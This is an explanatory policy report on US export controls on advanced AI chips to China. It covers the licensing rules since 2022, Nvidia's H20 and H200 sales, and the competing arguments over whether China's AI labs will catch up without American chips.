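# Export controls and the spread of AI capabilities between the United States, China and their allies

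## Background: the controls and what catching up means

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to obtain a government licence before they send China the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips or the machines for making them. The stated purpose is to keep an American lead in AI and to slow China's progress, especially where it serves the Chinese armed forces. Two administrations have since tightened the rules, relaxed them and tightened them again. Much of the dispute rests on the forecast that China will reach the same capabilities whatever the United States does. Some people infer that American firms may as well sell the chips, while others infer that American developers must not slow down. These inferences depend on different versions of the forecast, and it is easy to defend one version with evidence for the other.

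### Why a few governments can restrict the supply

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training or running it takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions, one step at a time, while an AI chip carries out thousands of multiplications at once. *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that running the same application on older or general-purpose chips costs tens to thousands of times as much. A country without AI chips can still train and run models, but it gets far less for its money, and the cost of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) can become prohibitive. This is why the debate is so often about "compute", the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and do research on them.

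IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* lists three steps in making such a chip: design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, a California company, dominates design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

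TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines. MacroPolo puts their price at more than $150 million each and the time to build one at 18 months. China cannot buy them. As Chan (2026) explained to a committee of the House of Representatives in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese factories have to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each layer several times, which leaves fewer working chips per wafer and makes each chip more expensive.

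The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), memory's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, and four American designers took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025.

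So the supply depends on a few companies in a few countries, most of them American allies or partners. If those governments agree to refuse a buyer, it cannot get the best chips elsewhere, at least until it can make its own. China also has leverage. In July 2025 the United States dropped a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

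### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to control exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. An exporter has to check what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, because any of these can trigger a licence requirement.

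Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all of them, which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance of approval. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports, from records that a House committee released, that companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868. It is unclear how many of those arrived. An approved sale still requires a willing buyer and a Chinese government that allows the purchase.

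Whether a chip needs a licence depends on a performance threshold. Since October 2023, BIS's main measure has been "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. Compute Law Blog explains that, under the rule now in force, BIS reviews direct exports from the United States case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions.

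Companies can design chips that fall just under an export threshold. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips. Link speed matters when thousands of chips train one model together, but each chip was still fast, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. A year later, BIS changed the threshold to count both total performance and performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then made the H20, which has much less processing power but kept its fast memory, so it was still good at running models that had already been trained. The Congressional Research Service tabulates these rules and chips. Nvidia sold what the rules allowed, which can fairly be called either evasion or compliance.

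Other restrictions depend on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of named organisations, including the telecoms and chip company Huawei, that need a licence for listed goods and often for others. Companies can restructure faster than BIS can add names. For example, Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese state-backed consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed business with American suppliers. For advanced chips, BIS has partly closed this gap with a licence requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, also needs a licence, as BIS restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

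The foreign direct product rule extends the controls beyond the American border. Without it they would achieve little, since most AI chips come from Taiwan. The rule places a foreign-made item under American law if it is the product of certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to anyone making chips for Huawei, so a Taiwanese factory needed American permission to fill Huawei's orders. In October 2023 BIS did the same for two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. American tools are so common in advanced factories that the rule reaches most of the world's leading-edge production.

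Other governments have not always welcomed the US controls. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and critic of the controls, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the first package drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will.

### The main rules since 2022

The list relies on the Congressional Research Service for most events up to September 2025. For November 2026, it relies on *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

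- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for chipmaking and supercomputing equipment, going to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changes the thresholds and catches the A800 and H800.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips; the Trump administration declines to enforce it from May 2025 and formally rescinds most of it in November 2026.
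- **April to August 2025:** The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, relents three months later, and approves them in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- **December 2025:** President Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% payment, and in January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves such chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
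- **November 2026:** BIS requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies large amounts of remote access, meaning the rented use of chips that somebody else owns.

The 2018 act forbids fees in connection with export licences, so the administration collects the 25% payment as an import tariff. H200s bound for China must first travel from Taiwan to the United States for laboratory testing, and the tariff is due when they arrive. The Congressional Research Service considers the legality of this arrangement debatable.

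### What "catching up" can mean

The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. If an American model first passes some test in January and a Chinese model first passes it in August, the lag on that test is seven months. Chan said in April 2026 that China's best models trailed by "several months or more".

How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader's ability, on some scale, doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L/d*. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of eight months, that factor is two. If the doubling time falls to four months, the gap in ability widens to a factor of four even though the lag is still eight months.

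"China will catch up" can mean either that China will reach today's American level at some later date, which hardly anyone disputes, or that the lag will shrink to zero. The first can be true without the second, because a follower can keep reaching the leader's past levels indefinitely while remaining behind.

The word "diffusion" is also ambiguous, because people use it for two processes. One is spread between states, where a capability first reached in one country is reached in another through copying, purchase, theft or independent work. The other is adoption, where a technology comes into use across one country's own firms, government and armed forces. A country can be quick at one and slow at the other. China could match an American model within months and still take many years to get the technology into most of its factories and hospitals. The lag measures spread between states, not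 adoption.

### Two beliefs under one phrase

"Catch-up regardless" is the belief that a rival's progress does not depend on what the leader does. The leader's actions include at least two separate choices: whether to sell chips to the rival, and how fast to develop its own models.

People who apply this belief to export controls expect Chinese developers to reach a given level of AI capability at about the same date with or without licensed American chips, because they will buy Chinese chips, rent or smuggle foreign ones, or manage with fewer. The argument that refusing to license the H200 merely moves the order from Nvidia to Huawei depends on this belief.

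If this belief is right, Chinese developers will reach that level at about the same date whether or not American developers pause. Anyone who says that a six-month American pause would cut the American lead by six months is assuming this.

Neither belief implies the other. A Chinese laboratory might have all the domestic chips it wants but improve its models mainly by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a stronger American model. Export controls would not affect it, but if the Americans stopped producing stronger models, it would soon run out of things to learn from. Another laboratory might have plenty of original ideas but run entirely on imported chips. An American pause would not delay it, but a well-enforced chip ban could stop it.

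Real laboratories fall somewhere between these. Chan attributes the short Chinese lag to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented overseas and distillation, though he thinks distillation can improve a model only up to a point. He also credits Chinese laboratories with real innovations. On that account, a pause or tighter controls would slow them somewhat, and the size of the delay matters. Eight months might matter little to a chipmaker planning for the next decade but a great deal to a government that needs the time to secure its computer networks.

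Someone can also consistently want to withhold chips from China and refuse to slow AI development in the United States. They need only believe that Chinese progress depends on American chips but not on American models.

### What people infer

People who agree about whether China can catch up may still disagree about export controls. Chan doubts that controls can halt China's progress in the long run but would keep them for the advantage they give now. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a similar doubt but wants to sell chips to China, arguing that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) presents both Huang's and Amodei's positions.

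Triolo rejects the race to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He describes policymakers in Washington as believing that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage. He fears that a government would attack its rival's data centres if it thought it was about to lose, and he would rather the United States and China agree on safety rules.

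| Policy | What it assumes about catch-up | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | China will soon have good chips of its own, so a ban mostly costs American firms their customers | Huang, in EconoTimes |
| Deny | Chinese progress depends on chips that China cannot yet make in quantity | Amodei, in EconoTimes |
| Concentrate on adoption | A lag of some months costs little if a country puts AI to wide use | Chinese policy, as Chan describes it |
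| Race on | China will keep its pace if America slows, and arriving first is decisive | American officials, as The Cairo Review describes them |
| Agree limits | Neither country can shake the other off, but each responds to what the other does | Triolo, in The Cairo Review |

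## The case for selling: China will build its own chips anyway

Jensen Huang starts his case for selling chips to China with a comparison to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became the world's largest equipment supplier. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. He fears that Huawei will use its protected home market to do the same in AI chips.

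Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. China can make good AI chips in time. It has the engineers (Huang often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese), plenty of electricity, and a government willing to spend.
2. A ban guarantees Chinese chipmakers their customers. A developer in Beijing who would rather have Nvidia chips has to order from Huawei, and the order helps pay for Huawei's next chip.
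3. Sales keep Chinese developers on American software. Programmers write for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own set of programming tools, and code written for CUDA needs reworking before it runs well on a Huawei chip. Developers who never have to leave CUDA have little reason to improve the alternatives.
4. Sales earn money that Nvidia can spend on designing better chips.

Supporters of selling conclude that the United States should sell China chips somewhat older than the best American companies can buy, but good enough that customers choose them over Huawei's. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) said the country is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." He added that America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than anyone else.

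Members of the Trump administration have made much the same argument. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, defended chip sales in July 2025 by saying he did not want to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for a large part of it with a weaker chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology.

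Supporters of the controls accept some of this. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, said on a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that without the controls China would use state subsidies to build some of the largest data centres in the world. He sees China's money and electricity as reasons to withhold chips, because chips are the one thing China cannot easily add.

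Recent Chinese models have made the forecast more persuasive. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after releases by the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. But a laboratory can train a good model on Nvidia chips that it bought before a ban, rented abroad or got from a smuggler, so the model's success is poor evidence that Huawei can replace those chips.

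The argument also contains a tension. If Chinese chipmakers will reach a given level on the same date whatever the United States does, American sales cannot slow them down, and the only gain from selling is revenue. If sales do slow Huawei, the date depends on American policy, and "China will build its own chips anyway" is too strong. Huang is arguing that policy matters. He told investors in May 2025 that export restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors, which means that the controls backfire. Showing this requires different evidence from showing that they do nothing.

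### The H20: four months from ban to sale

McGuire considers it an oversight that the Biden administration left the H20 legal. When the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, according to a summary of the company's filings by Game Industry Library (2025).

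That summer, the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in return for 15% of the proceeds. Officials stressed that the concession was small, calling the H20 only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

Almost nobody in China bought the H20. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that a few customers had licences but that Nvidia had recorded no revenue from the chip in China that quarter. By November, licensed sales had brought in about $50 million in total. Huang had estimated the Chinese AI market he hoped to compete for at $50 billion, about a thousand times as much.

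The Chinese government is part of the explanation. At the end of July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Investors seem to expect Chinese chipmakers to benefit. Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese AI chipmaker, rose 15.7% and became the most expensive in the country, according to another Fortune article (2025).

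The same article points to a weakness in selling older chips. The H20 was still better than anything Chinese companies could make, but they might soon offer something better than the United States would let Nvidia sell. To hold the Chinese market, Nvidia's chip has to beat Huawei's current product, so each time Huawei improves, the United States has to permit a better chip or give up the market. The argument for selling the H20 would therefore also support selling a stronger chip later.

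### The H200: many licences, few deliveries

In December 2025, President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment. The chip does roughly six times as many calculations per second as the H20. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) described the H200 as Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chip. That ranking makes "slightly older" a fair description and explains the alarm in Congress.

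BIS's January 2026 rule included conditions meant to protect American buyers. It capped shipments to China at half the volume of the same product sold in the United States and required exporters to certify that the sales would not leave American customers short. These conditions are close to Huang's principle that America should get more chips than any other country.

It was unclear whether Chinese companies would be free to buy. "We don't know. We have no clue," Huang said a few days before the decision, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Although BIS later approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, Nvidia said that H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for that quarter, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million.

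At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $890 million would buy roughly 35,000 chips, or 4% of the number approved. The true figure could be quite different, because the price is a guess, there may have been sales in other quarters, and the approvals include AMD's chips. But the error would have to be very large for sales to reach the level that critics feared or that Huang wanted.

Chinese restrictions, not American licences, held down H200 sales to China. Nvidia said in its quarterly filing that these restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of its financial year.

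On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then its acting chief executive, said that the company would no longer ship licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to Chinese data centres. The Chinese business magazine Caixin reported this in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast for the following quarter.

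Congress is unlikely to help Nvidia restart chip sales to China. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia of selling nearly a million advanced chips to China (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). That figure is hard to reconcile with the H200 revenue, but she may have been counting approvals, or H20s from earlier years. Scott mentioned three other senators with export-control proposals for the annual defence bill.

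### Do sales replace Chinese chips or add to them?

Suppose Nvidia sells China some amount of computing power, *M*, and a fraction *r* of it replaces chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have made and sold. China's total computing power then rises by *M*(1 − *r*), and Chinese chipmakers lose sales of *rM*. If Nvidia sells 100 units and *r* is 0.2, China gains 80 units of computing power and its chipmakers lose 20 units of sales. Huang's argument depends on *r* being high. If *r* is close to zero, selling takes almost no business from Huawei and gives Chinese developers more computing power.

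The fraction depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks buyers, an Nvidia sale takes a customer away from it. If Huawei already sells every chip its suppliers can produce, the Nvidia chip goes to a buyer who would otherwise have had none. McGuire points out that the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba complain of too little computing power, which suggests that Huawei does not lack buyers. He also thought the H200 sales then under discussion might match a whole year of Chinese production. If so, and if *r* were near zero, the sales would have doubled that year's new supply.

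The Chinese government's behaviour supports both sides of this argument. Officials would have little reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips unless they thought that free competition would hurt Chinese chipmakers, so they seem to agree with Huang on that point. But they also control the purchases, so they can prevent the harm by admitting enough foreign chips to cover a shortage and reserving the rest of the demand for Huawei. China then gets the extra computing power while Huawei keeps its protected market. The United States cannot make China accept the competition that licensed sales were supposed to bring.

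Someone who favours selling could answer that *r* leaves out slower effects. Even a chipmaker that sells everything it makes has to charge less when it competes with Nvidia, which leaves it less profit to reinvest. It also misses out on the most demanding customers, whose complaints often lead to better products. This seems right, and it would matter a great deal in an ordinary market, but in China state subsidies can replace the lost profit and officials can tell the demanding customers what to buy.

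Based on the evidence from 2025 and 2026, large sales would probably give Chinese developers more computing power and delay Huawei only slightly. This is a prediction, because sales never became large enough to have much of either effect.

### What software dependence is worth

According to the CUDA argument, the United States has some influence over a country whose developers rely on American tools, and a ban gives up that influence. The argument applies even if Huawei loses no sales. This dependence is real, because moving a large body of code to a different chip is slow and expensive.

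It is less clear how the United States would use this influence. The obvious way is to threaten to stop selling chips. McGuire notes that the threat would take a few years to have much effect, because chips already in Chinese data centres would keep running. He thinks renting out access gives more control, since an American cloud company can cut a customer off immediately. Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, supported the controls in 2022 but now doubts them. He replied that the company first has to know which customers are Chinese.

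The threat also works only on buyers who have not prepared for it. After the reversals over the H20, a sensible Chinese company would get its software working on Huawei chips even while it bought from Nvidia. It would have more reason to do so the more openly American officials talked about getting their customers addicted.

The ban also has not pushed Chinese developers off CUDA as thoroughly as supporters of selling suppose, because many still use Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Huang conceded at the December hearing that he now believes smuggling takes place (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Stricter enforcement would weaken this reply, since it would leave developers with fewer Nvidia chips and more reason to switch.

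Huang's 5G comparison is about other countries, where he fears that Huawei will set the standards. Huawei would need to export chips to do that, and as long as Chinese developers cannot get enough of them at home, every chip it sends abroad makes the shortage worse. The danger would grow if Chinese production overtook Chinese demand. The AI chip market also differs from 5G, where no American company made complete radio networks that Huawei's customers could buy instead. Nvidia, the leader in AI chips, is American, and a ban on sales to China leaves it free to compete for most of the world.

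### Nvidia's interest in the answer

Nvidia would profit from the policy that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, recommends. John Kennedy, a Republican on the Banking Committee, skipped a meeting with Huang because he did not consider Huang objective about chip sales, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. Warren has accused Huang of lobbying Congress to drop export restrictions from the previous year's defence bill. The government also has a financial interest once it takes 15% or 25% of the money from sales. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to verify the claims that can be checked.

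The claim about research money has weakened since it was made. When Huang described the $50 billion Chinese market in May 2025, losing it looked serious for a company with revenue of about $47 billion a quarter. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the year before. It had told investors to expect no data-centre computing revenue from China.

McGuire adds that American AI companies are desperate for chips, and that AI's demand for memory has raised the price of phones and computers. If factories and memory suppliers are already at their limit, a chip made for China uses capacity that could have served an American customer, so selling to China hardly changes Nvidia's total revenue.

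Nvidia does not appear to be short of funds for research either. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It expected operating expenses, which include research, of about $11 billion in the next quarter.

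## The case for denial: computing power can hold a lead

Supporters of the controls often agree with Huang that China will eventually make good chips of its own. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the Biden White House and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, sees "next to no likelihood" of preventing it. In a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that China usually buys a technology until it can make its own, shuts out the foreign supplier, and then goes after that supplier's customers abroad. He challenged anyone to name an industry where keeping China "addicted" to an American product had stopped this.

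Chhabra saw denial as a way to use the years before China succeeds. He expected AI to gain "transformative capabilities" within about three years and wanted China to be short of hardware during that time.

### The reasoning in October 2022

Before 2022 the United States used what officials called a sliding scale. It tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, so the products China could buy improved as American ones did. Three weeks before the October rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned this approach. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) argued that so much else depends on advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." McGuire, writing for CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations) about the H200 decision, described keeping the largest possible lead as American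 policy since 2022. Huang's plan to sell China slightly older chips is close to the earlier sliding scale.

Chhabra thinks the sliding scale only made sense in the 1990s. He says the idea of staying just two generations ahead caught on after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no rival planning to fight it, and that the Western allies had not taken that approach to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

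The case for restricting chips rests on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. If capability depends on compute, and compute depends on chips that a few allied countries make, then restricting chips restricts capability. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. On that path, a country short of chips would eventually be unable to train a frontier model.

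The easiest argument to make in public was that China used advanced chips to model nuclear explosions and design weapons. Chhabra agrees that it did, but says such work needs too few chips for export controls to affect it much. He says language models were already "a big focus" of the people who wrote the rules, which came out some weeks before ChatGPT. The controls therefore fall mostly on civilian companies. Chhabra accepts this because he believes no Chinese technology company can refuse to help the armed forces.

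### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the case at length. It starts from the expectation that within two years AI systems will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". The company fears that the Chinese government would use such systems to break into foreign networks and to automate repression, which now takes large numbers of human enforcers. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. If a Chinese laboratory had built that model first, the Chinese government could have used it on American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

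According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have the talent, electricity and data to compete but not enough compute. It says they have stayed close by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and by distilling American models. If the United States closes both routes, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the abilities that American models gain in 2028.

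In the second scenario, the United States leaves both routes open and loosens its chip controls. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap AI services abroad.

Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months. The forecast depends on curbing both distillation and smuggling, so export controls alone might not be enough. Anthropic argues that the two problems are connected, because a laboratory needs a certain amount of compute to distil a model effectively.

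Like Nvidia, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends. Its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and American developers might get the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China. Anthropic was already asking the government for tighter chip controls in 2025. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, worked on technology policy in the White House that introduced the controls.

### The elevenfold advantage

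*2028* includes an estimate that the United States will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it first strengthens its restrictions. Anthropic credits the estimate to "one study", which it does not name in the text. The figure describes what a stricter policy might achieve, not the gap in 2026.

Other estimates show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours strict controls, compares the computing power of chips made in 2026. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, considers sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates shares of the world's compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a rough figure for total capacity.

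| Source | American compute as a multiple of China's | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Study cited by Anthropic | About 11 | The United States tightens its restrictions |
| IFP | 21 to 49 | Chips made in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling |
| IFP | 1.2 to 6.7 | Chips made in 2026, with unrestricted H200 exports |
| Adamson and colleagues | 31 | No exports in 2026 and no smuggling |
| Adamson and colleagues | Under 4 | The United States approves B30A exports |
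| RAND | About 10 | Total capacity in 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | About 5 | China has 15% of world compute and countries other than the United States have 10% |

Part of IFP's range, the difference between 21 and 49, depends on whether developers can make good use of 4-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips can work with both 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and they do more operations per second with 4-bit ones.

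A bigger problem is that these are national totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. If China concentrated its chips in two or three laboratories, those laboratories could trail their American rivals in computing power by much less than China trails the United States.

The controls also explain only part of the gap in computing power. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies. Multiplying the fourfold difference in spending by the 1.6-fold difference in price gives a gap of about 6.4 times, most of which comes from spending. However, Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips, so the controls could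 also explain some of the difference in spending.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and let anyone download it. R1 came close to the best American models in some respects. DeepSeek had said that training the model R1 was built on cost about $6 million, and commentators compared this with the billions that American companies were spending.

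Many people concluded that the controls had failed. The United States had tried to keep China away from the frontier, and DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had nearly reached it using Nvidia's export-compliant H800 chips. Some also argued that scarcity had forced DeepSeek's engineers to find more efficient methods, which would mean the controls had helped close the gap.

Amodei replied in an essay that month that people were wrongly comparing the $6 million cost of one final training run with the billions spent on whole companies. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models people were comparing with DeepSeek's, for a few tens of millions of dollars. The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls every year as methods improve. Amodei thought DeepSeek's result was roughly in line with that trend, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company had got there first.

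*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests to rate 179 models on one scale of capability. It used three families of Meta models to estimate how capability rises with training compute when the method stays the same, and attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

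If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, a developer matching it a year later would expect to pay about $5 million, so DeepSeek's $6 million looks ordinary. But Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, which would put the expected cost anywhere between $30 million and $600,000. The evidence is therefore consistent with both Amodei's reading and the view that DeepSeek was unusually efficient.

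DeepSeek's success was also a poor test of the rules in force when it released R1. BIS had restricted the H800 fifteen months earlier, but companies could keep using chips they already owned. The episode shows that the 2022 threshold was too loose, but it gives little evidence of what a tighter one would do.

Chinese executives' own statements about chips are better evidence. If compute no longer mattered much, they would have little reason to complain about it. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The same executive dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry, which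 counts against Huang's argument.

These executives want to buy better chips, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic points out that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, and they have a reason to mislead too. The executives seem more credible because they admit, where investors and customers can hear, that their products suffer.

### If algorithms drive progress, why would chips decide the race?

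In December 2026 Anthropic gave its opponents a stronger argument than DeepSeek had. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures that AI companies normally keep secret. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarised them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run.

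Performing 10^26 operations in three months would take only roughly 32,000 H200 chips, since each performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in that time at 40% of its top speed. BIS approved more than 25 times as many chips for China, although few seem to have arrived. Export controls are very unlikely to keep a determined Chinese laboratory from assembling 32,000 by some route. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models may have needed more, since the company said only "most".

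The disclosure is hard to reconcile with *2028*, where Anthropic wrote seven months earlier that most gains in AI capability have historically come from using more compute. Both statements could be true if compute's share of the gains has fallen recently, but then history is a weaker guide to 2028 than the paper suggests. DIGITIMES reports that Anthropic also claims to lead with significantly less compute than its competitors. If Anthropic can stay ahead of OpenAI this way, a Chinese laboratory with less compute might also hope to overtake Anthropic.

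Ho and colleagues found a more even split between compute and algorithms. On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 of that, or a little over half. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so compute could account for most of the progress or very little of it.

These estimates also allow a rough check on Anthropic's 12 to 24 months. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has one eleventh of an American rival's training compute but knows all the same methods. It reaches the rival's present level once methods have become 11 times more efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this takes log 11 / log 6 = 1.3 years, or about 16 months, which is within Anthropic's range. With a fivefold compute gap, it takes 11 months. If the Chinese laboratory also triples its compute every year, closing an elevenfold gap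 takes only 10 months. Fast algorithmic progress therefore shortens the delay caused by a chip shortage but does not eliminate it.

That calculation assumes that the Chinese laboratory learns every new method as soon as the Americans do. Anthropic's main reply to the objection is that a laboratory has to discover methods, and discovery takes compute. Researchers have many ideas, most of which fail, and they can only find out which ones work by running experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it.

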